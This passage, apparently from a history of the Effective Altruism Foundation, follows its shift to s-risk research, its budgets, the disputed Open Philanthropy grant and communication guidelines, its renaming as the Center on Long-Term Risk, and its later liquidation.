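Meanwhile EAF's other projects left or shrank. In 2018 EAF began handing its community building in the German-speaking countries to local groups and to international organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. In January 2019 its wild-animal research merged with Utility Farm to form the independent Wild Animal Initiative. EAF also ended a political campaign in Zurich, which had persuaded the city to raise its development aid from $3 million to $8 million a year.

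REG was harder to give up because in 2018 it raised about $5.2 million that the poker players would not otherwise have given to those charities, more than five times EAF's own budget for the next year. EAF kept REG but decided not to expand it, partly because it was difficult to scale and partly because raising money for others did not directly serve EAF's main priorities. Only about a third of the money went to charities working on the long-term future. If EAF had simply wanted to move as much money as possible to good causes, REG would have deserved a larger role, but EAF's aim was now narrower.

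The case for regranting was weaker. EAF forwarded $2.5 million in tax-deductible donations in 2018, but donors would have given most of that anyway. EAF estimated the benefit after costs at $57,851 and started looking for another organisation to take over the service.

Stefan Torges became co-executive director alongside Jonas Vollmer in 2018. The budgets they and their successors planned were for the whole organisation:

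| Budget year | Planned budget | Expected FTE | Budget per FTE | Reserves when planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $925,000 | 12 | $77,000 | 18 months |
| 2020 | $994,000 | 7.4 | $134,000 | 15 months |
| 2021 | $1,830,000 | 13.7 | $134,000 | 6.5 months |

The 2020 budget was slightly larger than the previous one but paid for far fewer people. EAF had lost its free office space in Berlin and moved to London, where living costs were higher.

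FRI's share of the $994,000 cannot be determined. The full amount includes REG and regranting, but researchers' salaries alone would leave out the workshops and career advice that served the same purpose as the research. By the end of 2019, EAF was also doing only some of its research under FRI's name. The last budget that shows FRI's share is the plan for 2018, which allocated it a third.

### A research organisation without a research leader

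At the end of 2018 EAF admitted that it had changed its strategy too slowly. It had come to think that money was best spent on individual scholars, research groups and little-known organisations, which its old way of fundraising was badly suited to supporting. It had also put too little effort into planning, so staff had spent time on the wrong things. It regretted not having published a research agenda, which would have helped its own researchers and outsiders coordinate.

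A year later the Effective Altruism Foundation reported more problems. It was satisfied with its internal drafts but had not published enough, or even shared enough with other researchers. It had no lead researcher with academic experience and management skills. Its managers had not foreseen how much the turn to s-risk research would change everyone's daily work. These gaps were serious because the organisation had given up most of its other activities for research. Its staff had been hired partly to run campaigns, raise money and organise local groups, and a change in the board's priorities was not enough to turn them into a research institute.

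EAF tried to fix this in 2019 by moving its headquarters to Primrose Hill in London, where it hoped to keep staff more easily and work with researchers there and in Oxford. It hired Jesse Clifton, a doctoral student in statistics, part-time. Clifton was the main author of its new agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, which starts from the worry that powerful AI systems might try to get their way by threatening to cause suffering, and might carry out those threats. The agenda covers how AI systems could make credible commitments and bargain without destructive conflict. One proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it would treat as worth protecting, so that anyone threatening it would target that instead of what people care about.

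### The grant and the guidelines

Until 2018, people who worked on s-risks had little contact with those who worked on existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential. Both groups belonged to longtermism, the part of effective altruism that prioritises the long-term future, and both worried about AI. EAF had spent several years asking the existential-risk group, the larger of the two, for feedback. In response, it had cut back its public advocacy of suffering-focused ethics and put more effort into research on how to reduce s-risks, which it says it considered more pressing anyway.

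In July 2019 the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, awarded EAF $1 million over two years. The date comes from the grants list of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Spread evenly, the grant would have covered about half of EAF's 2020 budget, although EAF could also use some of the money for its own grants.

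Open Philanthropy shared EAF's aim of preventing suffering, but it thought that such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully. It therefore felt "ambivalent" about EAF's record, although it liked some of EAF's projects without reservation. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar organisations to emphasise goals that people with different values share.

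Nick Beckstead, one of the two grant investigators, was a philosopher at Open Philanthropy who had argued in his dissertation that the far future could be astronomically valuable. He and EAF's managers also worked together on two sets of guidelines for writing about the long-term future. EAF wrote one for people focused on suffering, and Beckstead wrote the other for people focused on existential risks.

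Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) begin *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* with a worry about violence. They think someone is particularly likely to do harm if they hold three beliefs at once: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value even against the wishes of nearly everyone else, and that one should act on one's ideas literally and creatively. Such a person might try to cause human extinction or obstruct efforts to prevent it. EAF already argued against the second belief, and the third was too central to effective altruism to discourage, so the first was left to address.

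They therefore recommend writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They advise writers who want to discuss that question anyway to go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments, and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. The advice covers blogs, social media and scholarly publications. They also advise writers not to lie or distort their views, and to put honesty before cooperation if the two conflict.

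Beckstead (2019), in *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, asks writers to acknowledge that humanity could survive into a future with a great deal of suffering, and not to imply that longtermism is only about preventing extinction. He also asks them to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject, for example that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist. Several of the movement's main organisations endorsed his guidelines, as did the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

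Neither document was public at first. Torges sent both to Simon Knutsson, the former FRI researcher, on 18 July 2019. Knutsson was by then a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, though FRI still listed him on its website. In his message, which Knutsson later published, Torges wrote that EAF would promote pessimism about the future and s-risks less than before. He expected this to be a good trade for EAF, because more widely read authors would take its perspective into account. EAF had already commented on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk and on important material by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

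Knutsson saw the arrangement as an attempt to suppress ideas. He asked FRI to remove him from its website on 29 July, and in October he published a long critical essay. He understood that the guidelines bound anyone EAF employed or funded, and he writes that EAF told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed them. He also gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. In another message, Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. Knutsson does not accuse anyone at EAF of malice, and thinks Torges sincerely believed this was the best way to help those who suffer.

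Knutsson asked both organisations in writing whether Open Philanthropy had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, or had suggested that the guidelines would make it larger or more likely. By his account, Torges first replied that he could not share more information, and then that EAF was not interested in engaging with Knutsson on the issue. Open Philanthropy, by Knutsson's summary, had nothing to add to its grant page. These refusals don't show that there was a condition, but they left his account of the private conversations unanswered.

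EAF made the guidelines public in December 2019. In its review of the year, it conceded that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner. But the public version dates from September, after Knutsson had criticised the version he saw in July. He thinks EAF may have toned down some of the wording, and EAF would not give him the July version.

A reader who commented on that review had a different objection, that the trade was lopsided. Classical utilitarians already think astronomical suffering would be terrible, so they give up little by mentioning it. The suffering-focused side had to present its own moral views less forcefully in return for money and more attention to s-risks. EAF replied that both documents called for moral uncertainty and honesty, that balanced arguments would be more persuasive to effective altruists, and that most people it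 had consulted approved. The reader then accepted that the arrangement might be fair, but still saw a difference in how the two sides treated each other's concerns.

The advice does differ, though less than the objection suggests. Beckstead asks optimists to point out their moral assumptions as well as practical risks. But he doesn't recommend that they avoid discussing how good the future could be overall, whereas EAF asks pessimists to avoid discussing how bad it could be. Tomasik's essay on astronomical suffering, from which much of FRI's work grew, would have been hard to write under EAF's advice.

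No document shows an explicit condition on the grant, but the guidelines and the money were clearly connected. Vollmer and his colleagues list better access to large donors among the benefits they expected from cooperation, and EAF's review cites the Open Philanthropy grant as an example of the interest from funders that the guidelines should bring. EAF had its own reasons for caution, though. Tomasik had warned years earlier that suffering reducers could become a "despised group", and Vollmer and his colleagues use the same phrase. The prospect of money and allies probably led EAF to turn an old habit of tact into a formal policy and extend it to people outside the organisation.

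EAF had promised to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020, but the Center on Long-Term Risk postponed this by a few months. Open Philanthropy continued its support, and by July 2022 its grants to EAF had reached nearly $2.3 million, according to the EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* page.

### A new name

On 6 March 2020 FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and EAF stopped using its own name in public except for its legal entities. EAF's version of the announcement, *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), describes CLR as the project that will "carry out most of our activities". Clifton, whom EAF had hoped to make lead researcher by the middle of the year, was already research director.

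Both old names had come to cause problems. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that "Foundational Research Institute" sounded grandiose for such a small group, and that outsiders had complained about it. British law protects the word "institute", which also suggested that the group mainly produced academic papers, when it also made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice. EAF had chosen its name for its work coordinating effective altruists in the German-speaking countries, which it no longer did. People in Britain could also easily confuse EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

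The staff and their contacts came up with over 600 ideas for a name. They decided to use the word "suffering" only in the tagline and mission statement, because academics and others outside the movement tended to associate it with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. Tomasik had made the opposite choice by putting "reducing suffering" in the title of his website. Both he and the staff wanted a name that would not put people off, but CLR's audience now included academics and AI researchers.

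### An independent charity

CLR grew quickly under its new name, although Vollmer left in June 2020 and it had to find a new director. That year it added six people to its research team and ran its first summer research fellowship, which received 67 applications and led to at least four hires. Clifton's agenda remained the main priority, but the researchers also began to study malevolence as a second source of s-risks, including how an AI might come to want to create suffering. The 2021 budget was almost twice the 2020 budget. Reserves fell, but the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a new non-profit that some CLR staff advised, promised to pay roughly its "fair share" of the costs.

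On 7 July 2021, when CLR was still legally a project of the Swiss foundation, the Charity Commission for England and Wales registered a separate charity to take it over. The Commission's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry lists "Effective Altruism Foundation" among the charity's previous names, so it seems to have started as a British EAF and changed its name later. CLR's operations moved to the new charity at the end of the year. It is a charitable incorporated organisation of the "foundation" type, in which the trustees are normally the only voting members, so like EAF it has no wider membership.

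Many of the same people remained in charge. Vollmer was a trustee from the day of registration. Max Daniel and Tobias Baumann, who had joined EAF's board in 2017, became trustees before the end of 2021. Linh Chi Nguyen followed in January 2022 and Torges in July 2023. The register now lists these five as the trustees.

EAF's charter begins with the lives of sentient beings, whereas CLR's first legal purpose is to advance education about emerging technologies such as AI, and its charitable objects don't mention suffering. A second clause lets the trustees pursue any other charitable purpose. CLR still describes its goal as reducing the worst s-risks, so the wording may only reflect English charity law, which recognises education as a charitable purpose.

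EAF records that running CLR was its biggest activity in 2021, and that supporting CLR, by then independent, was its largest programme in 2022. It doesn't specify what the support consisted of. Some of it was probably regranting, because a Swiss foundation could still take tax-deductible gifts from Swiss donors and pass them on.

EAF entered formal liquidation on 16 December 2024, according to its legal notice. The liquidator is Daniel Kestenholz, who worked part-time in CLR's operations team until 2020. The foundation's last president was David Althaus, co-author of FRI's 2016 paper on s-risks. The foundation still existed after that date, because a body in liquidation must settle its affairs before the register deletes it. As of 2025, neither the foundation nor its German sister association was active. On its last home page, the foundation asks visitors to support CLR, which "carries forward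 a similar mission".

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned a much smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022 because of a funding shortfall, but its spending rose from £1.72 million in 2022 to £2.01 million in 2023, when its income was £3.04 million. In 2024 it had 17 employees and spent £2.36 million, slightly more than it received. Its net assets at the end of that year would have covered about 13 months of spending at the 2024 rate. CLR names Macroscopic Ventures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among its institutional donors.

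Finding a lasting research leader has remained difficult. Mia Taylor, the interim research director, decided after six months to leave for Forethought, another research organisation, at the end of August 2025. She had concluded that she could do more good by working on other longtermist priorities. In the update that reported her decision, the Center on Long-Term Risk also described experiments on how large language models come to adopt undesirable personas, meaning stable patterns of bad behaviour that resemble a character. It was also doing conceptual work on "strategic readiness".
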